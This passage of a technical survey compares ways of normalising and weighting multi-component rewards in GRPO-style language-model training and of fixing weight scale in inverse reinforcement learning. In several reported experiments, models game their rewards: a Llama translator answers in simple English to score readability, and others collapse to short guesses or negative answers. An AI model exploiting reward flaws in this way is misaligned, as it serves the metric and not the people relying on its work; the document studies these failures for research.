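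With more than two components, the influence is equal only if the components don't overlap. If two of three components have a correlation of 0.9 with each other and none with the third, then after separate standardisation the overlapping components each have a correlation of 0.87 with the advantage and the third has 0.46, because standardising corrects for differences in size but still counts the shared part twice.

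In MO-GRPO, changing a component's units or multiplying it by a weight before standardising it has no effect on the advantages. A designer who raises the correctness weight from 1 to 100 in the reward function will get the same training run, apart from the effect of ε. MO-GRPO as published has no other weights. GDPO's weights do affect the advantages, because they multiply the components after standardisation. Its final normalisation across the batch cancels any factor common to all the weights, so the designer can still fix one weight at 1.

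### Tests on tool use, mathematics and translation

Liu and colleagues trained two sizes of the Qwen2.5 language model to call software tools. They sampled four outputs per question and gave equal weight to two rewards, a format reward of 0 or 1 and a correctness reward ranging from −3 to 3. They averaged the results over five training runs.

| Model and method | Tool-calling accuracy | Correct format |
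|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, GRPO | 30.18% | 76.33% |
| 1.5 billion, no division | 29.26% | 0% |
| 1.5 billion, GDPO | 32.81% | 80.66% |
| 3 billion, GRPO | 39.20% | 81.64% |
| 3 billion, GDPO | 40.87% | 82.23% |

The model trained without the division never learned the format. A likely reason is that in some groups all four outputs are equally correct and differ only in format. GRPO's division scales that difference up to be comparable with differences in other groups. Without the division, format rewards differ by at most 1, while correctness rewards in other groups can differ by up to 6. A larger format weight might have solved the problem.

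GDPO also did better than GRPO on mathematics problems, with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. When a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 was trained with GRPO, its correctness began to fall after about 400 steps, but with GDPO it kept rising. On AIME, a difficult mathematics contest, the model solved 23.1% of the problems after GRPO training and 29.4% after GDPO training. The original model solved 29.8% but exceeded the token limit in more than 90% of its responses, and both methods made this far less frequent.

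*MO-GRPO* tests English-to-Japanese translation, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. The readability scores varied more. A separate language model judged how often each trained model translated better than the model it started from.

| Starting model | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | MO-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarashina | 66.0% | 68.4% | 76.8% |
| Qwen | 53.0% | 69.6% | 88.8% |
| Llama | 35.6% | 42.6% | 68.8% |

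MO-GRPO also came first in both tests of translation into Chinese. In one case, the Llama model trained with GRPO learned to answer in simple English when asked for Japanese, which scored 0.99 for readability.

These results show that equal weights on the raw components were a poor choice, but they don't show that GRPO failed to maximise the reward. With Llama, GRPO lowered accuracy from 0.65 to 0.60 and raised readability from 0.67 to 0.90, so their sum rose from 1.32 to 1.50. MO-GRPO raised the sum only to 1.35. The comparison doesn't show whether GRPO with a smaller readability weight would have produced translations as good as MO-GRPO's.

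Separate standardisation can also help by reducing noise. *MO-GRPO* includes a test in which a program chooses among 50 options and receives three noisy rewards, with noise of about 10, 1 and 0.1. GRPO and Dr. GRPO learned slowly or failed on the less noisy rewards, while MO-GRPO improved all three. On average, all three rewards rank the options in the same order, so there was no trade-off between them. MO-GRPO learned faster because it gave the less noisy rewards more weight.

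### When only one component varies

Fixing the correctness weight at 1 and lowering another weight doesn't always change behaviour much. Liu and colleagues tested this by training a 7-billion-parameter model on the mathematics task with length weights of 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. Lowering the weight to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong responses on AIME by at most 0.4 percentage points with GRPO and 1.3 with GDPO. The share clearly rose only at 0.25. They attribute this to the two goals differing in difficulty, since a model can learn to be brief much sooner than it can learn to solve harder problems.

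With GRPO there is also an arithmetical reason, given in *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026). If every answer in a group is wrong, each total is either 0 or the brevity weight, and dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels that weight. With eight wrong answers of which two are short, the short ones get an advantage of 1.73 and the long ones −0.58, whether the brevity weight is 1 or 0.01. The same happens when every answer is correct. So lowering the weight can only affect groups in which correctness also varies. This can't explain GDPO's results, because GDPO applies the weight after standardising within the group.

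Li and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen3 on mathematics, with one reward for correct answers and another for answers under 200 tokens. Each score is the share of problems the model solves at least once in four attempts.

| Training method | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only, GRPO | 0.481 | 0.634 |
| Equal weights, GRPO | 0.138 | 0.220 |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1, GRPO | 0.202 | 0.213 |
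| Equal weights, Dr. GRPO | 0.174 | 0.212 |
| MO-GRPO | 0.151 | 0.217 |
| Brevity rewarded only when correct, GRPO | 0.453 | 0.581 |

In most of the failed runs, the model ended up writing a bare guess of about nine tokens. Part of this failure follows from the weights. Suppose a short guess is always wrong and a long attempt succeeds with probability p. Under weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the guess earns 0.1 and the attempt earns 0.9p on average, so guessing is better when p is below one in nine. Before training, the smaller model solved only 14% of the test problems within four attempts, so p must have been below one in nine for most of them. Even an algorithm that maximised the weighted sum perfectly would have trained the model to guess on those problems, at least until the model improved.

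Li and colleagues tested Dr. GRPO only with equal weights, so the table doesn't show whether a small brevity weight would work without the division. They tried several weights with GRPO, using a deliberately flawed second reward that favoured negative answers. With every weight from 0.1 to 0.5, the smaller model eventually gave almost nothing but negative answers. A weight of 0.1 was safe on the larger model, so a weight that works for one model may fail for another.

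### Rewarding brevity only in correct answers

Li and colleagues' successful method gives a wrong answer 0, a long correct answer 0.5 and a short correct answer 1. If every answer in a group is wrong, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that group, which is better than learning to guess. Compared with training on correctness alone, the method made answers 33% shorter on the smaller model and 44% shorter on the larger one. The method requires choosing which component to rely on. Li and colleagues train briefly on each component alone and choose the one that moves the model least from where it started. They call this component the anchor, which is not the same as an anchor weight.

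Liu and colleagues also tried giving the length reward only for correct answers, on the 7-billion-parameter model. With equal weights, AIME accuracy rose from 50.2% to 53.3% under GRPO and from 53.1% to 57.7% under GDPO. But the share of overlong responses also rose, from 2.1% to 29.2% under GRPO and from 0.2% to 12.3% under GDPO. Changing the weights now had a more predictable effect. As they lowered the length weight from 1 to 0.25, keeping the correctness weight at 1, the share of overlong responses rose steadily.

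A conditioned reward of this kind isn't a weighted sum of the original components, because its second term is the product of correctness and brevity. When the components are rewarded separately, any positive brevity weight gives a short wrong answer a higher reward than a long wrong one, whereas the conditioned reward scores them equally at every weight. The designer still has only one ratio of weights to choose.

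### Preserving the weights or the influence

*Preference-Conditioned Group-Relative Policy Optimization for Terminally Constrained Multi-Objective Control* makes the case against standardising components separately. If w_i is a chosen weight and s_i is the spread of component i in the group, the effective weight, rescaled so that all the weights sum to one, is

(w_i / s_i) / (w₁/s₁ + … + w_K/s_K).

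The spreads depend on the current policy, so the effective weights do too. With weights of (0.5, 0.5) and spreads of 1 and 5, they are

0.5 / 0.6 ≈ 0.83 and 0.1 / 0.6 ≈ 0.17.

Adding the rewards before normalising them keeps the weights at (0.5, 0.5) but makes the components' influence unequal. The next table shows both effects for these spreads, with each pair of numbers rescaled to sum to one.

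| Order | Effective weights on the raw components | Weights on the standardised components |
|---|---|---|
| Add, then normalise | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.17 and 0.83 |
| Normalise, then add | 0.83 and 0.17 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

Neither order can keep both columns at (0.5, 0.5) when the spreads differ. The paper and *MO-GRPO* agree on this arithmetic but differ on which column the designer cares about.

The paper tests this on a simulated hybrid truck with six costs, including fuel, battery ageing and exhaust emissions. A single policy takes the weights as an input, so an engineer can change the trade-off later without retraining. The battery has to end each trip within 0.2 percentage points of 55% charge. When the training code normalised each cost separately, the battery ended up to 0.3 points above that band, and changing the weights had little effect on the policy's behaviour. This would be expected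 if the spreads were overriding the weights. However, each variant had only one training run, so chance could account for some of the difference. Fixed reference values had also already put the six costs on a common scale, which removed the main reason for normalising them separately.

### Learned weights on constraints

Preserving the weights' influence matters more when an algorithm learns them to enforce limits. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* gives each constraint a penalty of 1 if an output violates it and 0 otherwise. If 1% of outputs violate a constraint, its penalty has a spread of about 0.1. Suppose the main reward has a spread of 1, and its weight has fallen to 0.1 while the constraint's has risen to 0.9. If the code adds the rewards before normalising them, the constraint contributes 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, slightly less than the main reward's 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, despite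 having nine-tenths of the weight.

The paper reports a similar result for a model trained to drive in simulation. When rewards were added before normalising, the weight on staying within the drivable area rose almost to its maximum, but compliance still missed its target. With separate normalisation, compliance improved within about 1,000 training steps. Separate normalisation also gave a higher overall driving score, out of 1, with 0.774 against 0.743 on real scenes and 0.516 against 0.436 on harder synthetic ones.

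The paper also proves that when rewards are added before normalising, changing one learned weight changes the spread of the total, and therefore the size of every other component's contribution. Every component in a group is divided by the same spread, so the division can't change the ratios between the raw components within that group, but it does change how much the group counts relative to others.

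The paper's experiments on school mathematics problems used brevity as the main reward, with limits on wrong answers and faulty formatting. Normalising the components separately raised the share of correct answers from 0.640 to 0.712 with 1.5 billion parameters, from 0.751 to 0.802 with 3 billion, and from 0.731 to 0.887 with 7 billion. GDPO, which has no limits, scored 0.768 with 7 billion parameters, and its answers were about half as long. GDPO also normalises the components separately, so the limits must account for much of the difference in accuracy.

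The paper acknowledges that separate normalisation doesn't preserve the original constrained objective exactly. The mismatch matters less here than for the truck, because the algorithm can adjust the learned weights to suit the new divisors.

### Keeping the sum and changing the divisor

Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, propose a third method. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the total, which is the square root of the sum of all the variances and covariances of the components. A component with a large spread dominates that sum. CorrGRPO replaces every covariance with the corresponding correlation, so each varying component counts equally in the divisor:

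A_i = (R_i − mean) / ( √(sum of all correlations) + ε).

The numerator is the same as in GRPO, so within a group CorrGRPO keeps the designer's weights and changes only the size of the update. Unlike GRPO, however, its advantages depend on the overall scale of the weights. Multiplying every weight by 10 multiplies the numerator by 10 and leaves the correlations unchanged, so the advantages become ten times as large. A designer who fixes one weight at 1 still has to choose the overall scale, as with Dr. GRPO.

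Hu and colleagues trained four sizes of a coding model with seven reward components. The table shows the average share of problems solved at the first attempt on four benchmarks.

| Parameters | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 25.96% | 25.95% | 28.05% |
| 1.5 billion | 35.59% | 35.40% | 36.39% |
| 3 billion | 43.29% | 43.41% | 45.56% |
| 7 billion | 47.28% | 48.88% | 51.49% |

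GDPO clearly beat GRPO only at the largest size. CorrGRPO's lead is also evidence against the idea that the loss of distinct advantages explains GRPO's weaknesses. In Liu and colleagues' two-output example, CorrGRPO gives the same advantages, ±0.5, for totals of (0, 1), (0, 2) and (1, 2), because the divisor doubles when both components differ.

The cause of CorrGRPO's gain isn't clear. The largest weight in the coding reward was 0.6 and every component lay between 0 and 1, so no weighted component could have a standard deviation much above 0.3. When the components are positively correlated, this makes CorrGRPO's advantages at most about a third the size of GRPO's. Hu and colleagues report that their models stayed more random for longer, which they think helped exploration. Smaller GRPO updates might have had the same effect.

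### Components that barely vary or that conflict

Normalising each reward component separately can let a trivial difference decide which output training favours. He, Bi and colleagues (2026) point out in *SAW* that when a model has nearly mastered a component, the remaining differences are mostly noise. Suppose that four outputs score 0.90, 1.00, 0.95 and 0.95 on a nearly mastered component, and 0.5, 0, 0 and 0 on one that the model is still learning. The first output has the highest total, 1.40, and the second has 1.00. After separate standardisation, the first scores −1.41 + 1.73 = 0.32 and the second scores 1.41 − 0.58 = 0.84, so training favours the second.

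He and colleagues therefore weight each component by its standard deviation divided by its mean. In this example, the component that the model is still learning gets about 98% of the weight, and the first output is best again. Multiplying by the standard deviation largely undoes GDPO's division by it, so the result is close to dividing each component by its mean. The weight also depends on where a component's zero lies, since adding a positive constant to the scores raises the mean and lowers the weight.

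On a later version of the tool-calling benchmark, He and colleagues found that GDPO scored higher than GRPO with a 1.5-billion-parameter model (33.82% against 32.55%) but lower with a 3-billion-parameter model (35.58% against 36.27%). With their weighting, GDPO scored 34.02% and 36.62%. They averaged four evaluations, which doesn't remove the variation between training runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

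Conflicts between components may cause other failures. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, describes four attempts to train a search agent with separate normalisation, using Verma's own variant, also named GDPO. None beat a single summed reward that gave credit for good search habits only when the answer was correct. Verma blames correlations between the components, since a thorough search tends to find better answers but also uses more resources. The formula in *MO-GRPO* supports part of this. After separate standardisation, two components with a correlation of −0.8 each have a correlation of only 0.32 with the advantage, compared with 0.71 for independent components. But Verma's evidence comes from one small-scale task, and one of the four runs ran out of memory and ended early.

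### Choosing the order

The right procedure depends on what the designer means by a weight.

| Meaning of the weight | Procedure | What the designer can fix |
|---|---|---|
| A price per unit that holds across all prompts | Add, subtract the mean, and don't divide | One weight, then tune the overall size |
| A price per unit within each prompt | Add, then divide by the group's spread | One weight |
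| A share of influence on learning | Normalise each component, then weight and add | One of the weights applied after normalising |
| A learned multiplier that enforces a limit | Normalise each component, then weight and add | The main objective's weight, or the sum of the weights |
| A strict priority | Pay the lesser component only when the main one is satisfied | The main component's weight |

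If the components have very different spreads but the weights are prices, the designer can correct the units with fixed reference values, as in the truck experiment, and then add the components before normalising. Normalising each component separately is a better starting point when the components are reward-model scores with no natural units, provided none is nearly constant.

Weights tuned under one order don't carry over to the other. If the two rewards have spreads of 1 and 5 and the best weights with GDPO are (1, 1), the equivalent weights for GRPO are (1, 0.2). This equivalence holds only while the spreads keep that ratio.

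## Fixing the scale of weights inferred from behaviour

A designer usually chooses weights and then looks for a good policy. *Inverse reinforcement learning* instead starts from an agent's behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. Control engineers call this *inverse optimal control* and usually describe the agent as minimising a weighted sum of costs. In *A Robustness Analysis of Inverse Optimal Control of Bipedal Walking*, Rebula, Schaal and colleagues (2019) want to find out what people minimise when they walk, so that humanoid robots can minimise the same thing.

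Inferring reward weights from behaviour requires a *behavioural model*, an assumption about how behaviour depends on the reward. The simplest assumption is that the agent behaves optimally. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change which policies are optimal, so under this assumption no amount of behaviour can reveal the overall size of the weights.

### What optimal behaviour reveals

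Suppose that someone sees the robot choose the moderate policy and wants to infer its speed weight s and its energy weight e. The moderate policy must be at least as good as the fast and idle ones, so

7s − 2e ≥ 10s − 6e and 7s − 2e ≥ 0.

Weights of (1, 1) satisfy both inequalities, as does every other point on the ray from the origin through (1, 1). The rays for all other ratios of e to s between the earlier limits of 0.75 and 3.5 also satisfy them. No negative value of s satisfies both, so the observer can safely fix the speed weight at 1.

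Weights of (0, 0) also satisfy the inequalities, whatever the robot does, because they make every policy worth zero. *On inverse optimal control via polynomial optimization* (Rouot and Lasserre, 2017) lists the zero cost among several that fit any data. Another is g², when every possible path obeys some equation g = 0, because every path then has zero cost and is optimal. Fixing the weight on a time penalty doesn't help when all episodes have equal length, because the penalty is the same for every policy and weights of zero on speed and energy still explain any behaviour.

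Sometimes the observed behaviour is optimal only if all the weights are zero. Suppose the robot has a fourth policy with a speed of 6 and an energy use of 3, and the observer sees it choose that one. Mixing the fast, moderate and idle policies in proportions of about 41%, 27% and 32% gives the same speed and energy use, so whatever the weights, the fourth policy's value is a weighted average of the other three. It can be the best only if all three values are equal, which requires both weights to be zero. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, prove a general version of this for rewards that are linear in known features. An observer who fixes the speed weight at 1 will find no solution, which is a sign that the components or the behavioural model are wrong.

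### Moving the known weight to the other side

When the agent can vary its actions continuously, its behaviour gives equations instead of inequalities. Suppose that it sees a number x, chooses an input u, and wants to minimise

w₁(x + u)² + w₂u².

At the best input the derivative is zero, so w₁(x + u) + w₂u = 0. If the agent chooses −3 when x is 4 and −6 when x is 8, the two equations are

w₁ − 3w₂ = 0 and 2w₁ − 6w₂ = 0.

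Mathematicians call such a system *homogeneous* because every right-hand side is zero. Its solutions are (3, 1), all multiples of (3, 1), and (0, 0). Setting w₂ to 1 and moving its terms to the right gives

w₁ = 3 and 2w₁ = 6,

which have one solution.

Self, Abudia and Kamalapurkar (2020), in *Online inverse reinforcement learning with unknown disturbances*, do this in a larger problem, where one agent watches another while the same unknown disturbance acts on both. At each moment, optimal behaviour must satisfy an equation that is linear in three groups of unknowns: the weights on the state, the weights on the control inputs, and the coefficients of the value function. They stack the equations from many recorded moments into a matrix with one column per unknown. They then treat the weight on the first control input as known and move its column to the right-hand side.

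The remaining unknowns have a unique solution if the remaining columns are independent, which the observer can check by computing the matrix's rank. Fixing a control weight is safe in this problem because all the control weights are assumed to be positive. In the simulation, the true cost was the square of the second state variable plus the square of the input. With the input's weight fixed, the estimated weights on the two state variables converged to their true values of 0 and 1.

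### When the demonstrations are noisy

If the agent makes small errors, only all-zero weights satisfy every equation exactly. Choosing weights by minimising the average squared violation requires a constraint, because without one the minimum is at zero. *Maximum Likelihood Methods for Inverse Learning of Optimal Controllers* (Menner and Zeilinger, 2020) proves this for linear systems with quadratic costs.

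A constraint rules out setting every weight to zero, but the estimated weights then depend on which constraint is chosen. Suppose x is 4 or −4 equally often, and the agent's inputs differ from the best ones by random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. With plenty of data, minimising the squared violation gives these estimates of w₁/w₂, whose true value is 3.

| Constraint | Estimate of w₁/w₂ |
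|---|---|
| w₂ = 1 | 2.20 |
| w₁ = 1 | 3.36 |
| Unit length | 3.22 |
| Weights sum to one | 3.00 |

The violation equals w₁x + (w₁ + w₂)u, so errors in u add 0.25(w₁ + w₂)² to the average square of the violation. The sum-to-one rule keeps that amount constant, while the other rules let the method reduce it by distorting the ratio of the weights. This advantage is specific to the example. If each unit of input moved the state twice as far, the errors would be multiplied by 4w₁ + w₂, and the sum-to-one rule would give a wrong answer too.

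Menner and Zeilinger avoid the problem by using maximum likelihood methods to find weights whose optimal inputs are closest to the observed ones. In the example, the optimal input is −w₁x/(w₁ + w₂), which depends on the weights only through their ratio, so with plenty of data every constraint gives an estimate of 3.

A comparison of least-squares and likelihood methods used two simulated systems with four cost weights, fixing one weight at its true value of 1. It included 1,000 trials at each of 169 combinations of input noise and starting-state noise. As the noise increased, the least-squares method's errors grew faster than those of the likelihood methods. The likelihood methods took longer, with median times of 1.2 and 3.1 seconds on the linear system, compared with 0.15 seconds for least squares.

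Other methods need a constraint because their objective contains a fixed number or favours large differences. Rebula and colleagues generate many alternatives to an observed walk and look for weights that give the observed walk a lower weighted sum of components than every alternative, preferably by a wide margin. Doubling every weight would double the margins without explaining the walk any better, so they give the weight vector unit length. They also keep each weight between 0.001 and 0.999 to avoid degenerate results, so the method can never drop a component entirely. The effect of fixing the length depends on the components' units, and they multiply one of the three components by 0.001 to allow for this.

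*Interpreting and Improving Optimal Control Problems with Directional Corrections* (Barron and Zhang, 2025) infers weights from corrections, such as that a robot should have moved faster at some point. The method requires non-negative weights with a fixed total. It tries to make each component's weighted pull agree with the corrections by a margin of 0.001. Without the fixed total, larger weights would meet this margin more easily wherever the component already agrees. In a simulated path-following task with six components, the robot's plan needed no more corrections after 22 rounds. Under these constraints, only the ratios between the weights are informative about the behaviour.

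### Noisy choices and the temperature

People often choose an option that isn't the best, and they do so more often when the options are close in value. A *logistic* model of choices between pairs uses this. It gives the probability of choosing run A over run B as

1 / (1 + exp(−βd)), with d = w₁ × (extra speed of A) + w₂ × (extra energy use of A).

The *inverse temperature* β is 1 divided by the temperature, so a larger β means more consistent choices. The energy weight w₂ is negative because the model adds both terms.

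The weights appear only multiplied by the inverse temperature β, so we can estimate βw₁ and βw₂ from the data but not β, w₁ and w₂ separately. Suppose the estimated coefficients are 2 and −1. The weights could be (1, −0.5) with β = 2, (2, −1) with β = 1, or (4, −2) with β = 0.5, and all three give the same probability for every choice. If another person's coefficients are 1 and −0.5, they have the same priorities, but we can't tell from the data whether they care less about both components or just choose less consistently.

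The analyst can fix the speed weight at 1 and estimate β, or fix β at 1 and estimate both weights. Fixing both numbers at 1 forces the speed coefficient to be 1, but the first person's is 2. Suppose this person compares pairs in which run A is one unit faster and uses one more unit of energy. The exponent βd is 2 − 1 = 1, so they choose A about 73% of the time. With the speed coefficient forced to be 1, the model can fit this only with an energy weight of zero, and the analyst would conclude that the person doesn't care about energy. If A were two units faster and used three more units of energy, fixing both numbers at 1 would give an energy weight of −1/3. Fixing both is safe only if the analyst knows one of them from other evidence.

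The same applies to choices among more than two options. If the robot picks the moderate policy 73% of the time, the fast one 27% and the idle one 0.5%, the logarithms of the ratios between these probabilities give

4e − 3s = T and 7s − 2e = 5T,

where T is the temperature. The solution is s = e = T. If the observer knows that the temperature is 1, the weights must be (1, 1). If not, every positive multiple of (1, 1) is possible. Watching a perfectly optimal robot, by contrast, showed only that the ratio lay between 0.75 and 3.5. The robot's mistakes reveal the sizes of the gaps between its options.

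A known temperature fixes the scale of a reward inferred from a *Boltzmann policy*. Such a policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(βQ), where 1/β is the temperature and Q is the value of taking the action and acting optimally afterwards. Skalse and Abate show that, at a known temperature, only potential shaping and redistribution across next states leave the policy unchanged. Their theorem is consistent with the scale ambiguity because it takes the temperature as given.

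They also show that if the assumed temperature is wrong, the inferred reward is a positive multiple of the true one, apart from the same two changes, so it still ranks all policies correctly. They prove that a wrong temperature is the only error in the Boltzmann model of behaviour that always preserves the ranking. Even a small error in the assumed discount or transition probabilities can make the inferred reward very wrong.

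The temperature can also serve as the unit of reward. In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) infer a reward from an expert in one environment and use it to train a policy in another. They set the expert's temperature to 1 and express the new policy's temperature relative to it. At a temperature of 0.5, differences in value influence the new policy twice as strongly as they influenced the expert. An analyst who fixes a weight instead has to express the new policy's temperature relative to the expert's estimated temperature.

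### Setting the reward of a reference action

Economists who model repeated choices often set the reward of one option, such as buying nothing, to zero and call it the *outside option*. If a shopper's rewards for buying nothing, tea and coffee are 3, 4 and 5, subtracting 3 from each gives 0, 1 and 2 and leaves every choice probability the same. This fixes the zero point but not the scale, because rewards of 0, 10 and 20 give the same probabilities at a temperature ten times as high. The economist still has to fix the temperature or one non-zero difference between rewards.

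When choices have later consequences, each state needs its own zero point. Hao and colleagues describe a general way to set it, by choosing a policy and requiring its average reward in each state to equal a chosen number. Setting the reward of one action to zero is a special case, as is making the rewards in each state sum to zero. They call the chosen policy an anchor, but unlike an anchor weight, it removes the ambiguity created by potential shaping rather than the ambiguity of scale.

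The choice of zero point is harmless in the environment where the analyst inferred the reward, but it can matter elsewhere. Suppose an agent can stop for a reward of 0, or continue for a reward of −1 now and 1.5 at the next step, where it has only one action. With a discount of 0.9, continuing is worth −1 + 1.35 = 0.35, which is better than stopping. If the analyst sets the reward at the next step to zero, the immediate reward for continuing has to be 0.35 to keep the same value. If the discount then falls to 0.5, continuing is really worth −1 + 0.75 = −0.25, but the inferred reward still gives 0.35. The analyst would wrongly recommend continuing, and rescaling the reward wouldn't help.

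### Ambiguities that survive a fixed weight

In linear–quadratic control, shaping can leave weights undetermined even after the analyst has fixed one of them. The state changes linearly, and the cost is a weighted sum of squares and products. The best input is the state multiplied by a set of numbers called *gains*, which vary over time if the task has a deadline and are otherwise constant. Yu and Ni (2026), in *Structure and Conditioning in Finite-Horizon Continuous-Time Inverse Linear Quadratic Regulation*, point out that multiplying all the cost weights by the same positive number leaves the gains unchanged. They fix the scale through the weights on the inputs, which for a single input means setting its weight to 1.

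Take a cart with position p and velocity v, whose acceleration is the input u. Suppose that its task has no deadline and that its cost at each moment is

q₁p² + q₂v² + 2apv + u².

The weight on u² is fixed at 1. Solving the control problem gives the best input as −k₁p − k₂v, with

k₁ = √q₁ and k₂ = √(q₂ + 2√q₁).

The weight a doesn't appear in either gain. If q₁ and q₂ are both 1, the gains are 1 and about 1.73 for any a between −1 and 1, the range in which the cost can never be negative. An observer who knows the gains can calculate q₁ and q₂ but not a.

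This is because 2pv is the rate at which p² changes, so over a whole run the term 2apv adds up to a times the difference between the final and initial values of p². Every successful controller brings the cart from a given starting position to zero, so the term adds the same total for all of them. This is potential shaping in continuous time. Rouot and Lasserre's normalisation, which fixes the total of the weights on the squared terms, wouldn't help here, because that total is 3 whatever the value of a.

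The observer can remove the ambiguity by assuming that the cost contains no product of position and velocity. A deadline can also help, because the cart may not have reached zero when time runs out. The term then adds *a* times the final value of *p*², which affects how the cart should behave near the end. But if the true cost includes an unknown penalty on the final position, a change in that penalty can cancel this effect. Yu and Ni rule out this cancellation by assuming that the final penalty is a known multiple of the running cost on the state.

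Qu, He and Duan (2024), in *3DIOC*, give a test for whether fixing the scale is enough to determine the weights. They build a matrix from the recorded inputs and outputs and count the independent directions in which the unknowns can change without violating the equations. If there is only one, every solution is a multiple of the true weights, so fixing the scale is enough. If there are more, fixing one weight may leave others undetermined. They fix the scale by requiring the smallest eigenvalue of the weight matrices to be 1, which for diagonal matrices means setting the smallest weight to 1.

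### How the anchor affects priors and standard errors

When an analyst fits a logistic model by maximum likelihood, the choice of anchor doesn't affect the predicted probabilities, provided that the anchor's true weight has the assumed sign and isn't zero. The choice does affect them if the analyst adds a prior or a penalty. For example, if the analyst fixes the speed weight at 1 and gives the energy weight a normal prior centred on zero, the prior favours the conclusion that energy hardly matters. Fixing the energy weight and putting the same prior on the speed weight favours the conclusion that speed hardly matters. A penalty on the squares of the free weights has the same effect.

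A prior on the logarithm of the ratio avoids this if it is symmetric around zero, since swapping the two weights only changes the logarithm's sign. The prior still depends on the units, and it assumes that neither weight is zero or has the wrong sign. Another option is to fix the temperature and penalise both coefficients. A penalty that shrinks the coefficients from (2, −1) to (1, −0.5), for example, keeps the modelled person's priorities the same but makes their choices less consistent.

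Some penalties have no effect once the weights are normalised. Rouot and Lasserre describe an earlier method that penalises the sum of the absolute values of the cost's coefficients. This penalty produces simpler costs that fit less well. If the weights are non-negative and sum to one, the penalty is always 1, so it doesn't affect which weights are chosen.

The anchor has no standard error, because the analyst chose its value. Any uncertainty about its size relative to the other components shows up in their standard errors instead. Let a be the estimated coefficient of the anchor and b the coefficient of another component, so the reported weight is r = b/a. The *delta method* approximates the ratio by a straight line near the estimates, which gives

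SE(r) ≈ (1/|a|) √( SE(b)² + r² SE(a)² − 2r Cov(a, b) ),

where SE is the standard error and Cov is the covariance between the two estimates. A small a makes this large in two ways, because it increases both 1/|a| and r. In the next table, each coefficient has a standard error of 0.2, the estimates are uncorrelated, and energy counts as a penalty so that both coefficients are positive.

| Speed coefficient | Energy coefficient | Anchor | Other weight | Standard error |
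|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | Speed | 0.5 | 0.11 |
| 0.2 | 1 | Speed | 5 | 5.1 |
| 0.2 | 1 | Energy | 0.2 | 0.20 |

The last two rows use the same data. With speed as the anchor, the energy weight of 5 seems almost completely uncertain, although the data show quite clearly that energy matters. With energy as the anchor, the speed weight is 0.2, with an approximate 95% interval from −0.2 to 0.6, so speed matters less than energy and may not matter at all.

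In the second row, the delta method's approximation is also poor, because the speed coefficient could easily be zero and the ratio jumps from very large positive to very large negative values as its denominator passes through zero. Fieller's method avoids the approximation by testing each possible ratio against the data. Its 95% set contains all ratios above about 1.5 and all ratios below about −5, which is equivalent to a speed weight between about −0.2 and 0.67 with energy as the anchor. An analyst can therefore estimate the coefficients first and then choose as the anchor one that is clearly different from zero.

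### Judging the recovered weights

The ordinary distance between two weight vectors is misleading because it depends on their scale. Suppose the robot's true weights are (1, 1) and two methods recover (10, 9) and (1, 0.5). The distance from the true weights is about 12 for (10, 9) and only 0.5 for (1, 0.5), yet only (10, 9) correctly makes the moderate policy best. Dividing each vector by its speed weight gives energy weights of 0.9 and 0.5, which are directly comparable with the true value of 1. The angles from the true vector, about 3 and 18 degrees, also rank the two answers correctly.

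However, the angle between two weight vectors depends on the units. If the robot records energy in a unit a thousandth of the size, the true weights (1, 1) become (1, 0.001) and the recovered weights (1, 0.5) become (1, 0.0005). The angle between them falls from 18 degrees to 0.03, although the true energy weight is still twice the recovered one. The analyst therefore has to put the components in the same units, and preferably on comparable scales, before comparing angles.

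Comparing weights is not enough if components overlap or if the two rewards use different components. In those cases, the analyst can use STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), a family of distances that Skalse and Abate base on the representative rewards described earlier. The analyst removes shaping and redistribution from each reward, divides what remains by its size, and measures the distance between the two results.

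In their standard version, the representative is the equivalent reward with the smallest Euclidean length. The last step takes half the Euclidean distance, so the result lies between 0 and 1. For the robot's single decision under weights of (1, 1), subtracting the average value and dividing by the length gives about 0.27, 0.53 and −0.80. The distance from (1, 1) is 0.04 for (10, 9), 0.16 for (1, 0.5) and 1 for (−1, −1).

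Skalse and Abate prove that a small STARC distance limits how much an agent can lose by optimising the wrong reward, measured as a share of the gap in value between the best and worst policies. They also prove that a large distance makes a large loss possible. With weights of (1, 0.5), the robot would choose the fast policy, whose true value is 4, while the best policy's is 5. It would lose 1, a fifth of the gap between the best and worst policies.

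EPIC, or Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, is an older distance that Gleave and colleagues introduced in 2021. It doesn't require the environment's transition probabilities. The analyst chooses one distribution over states and another over actions, draws S, S′ and A from them independently, and replaces each reward r(s, a, s′) with

r(s, a, s′) + E[ γr(s′, A, S′) − r(s, A, S′) − γr(S, A, S′) ].

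This removes potential shaping. The analyst then calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of transitions, and the distance is √((1 − ρ)/2). Positive scaling and added constants don't change a correlation, so no separate division is necessary. If each of the robot's three policies counts equally, EPIC also gives a distance of 0.16 between (1, 1) and (1, 0.5).

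EPIC and STARC distances generally differ. EPIC treats two rewards as different if they differ only by redistribution across next states, even when they rank all policies the same way in the given environment. Skalse and Abate report that EPIC also limits the possible loss, but that STARC's guarantees are much stronger.

An analyst can also train a policy on the recovered weights and compare its behaviour with the original. Menner and Zeilinger judge their methods this way, dividing the difference between the two input sequences by the size of the true sequence. Rebula and colleagues first test their method on simulated walkers with known cost weights. They then add measurement noise, give the method the wrong body masses or walking speed, and include cost components that the walker doesn't use.

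If the reward is meant for a new environment, the analyst has to test it there as well. In the example of stopping or continuing, the STARC distance between the true and inferred rewards is 0 with a discount of 0.9, but 1, the maximum, with a discount of 0.5.
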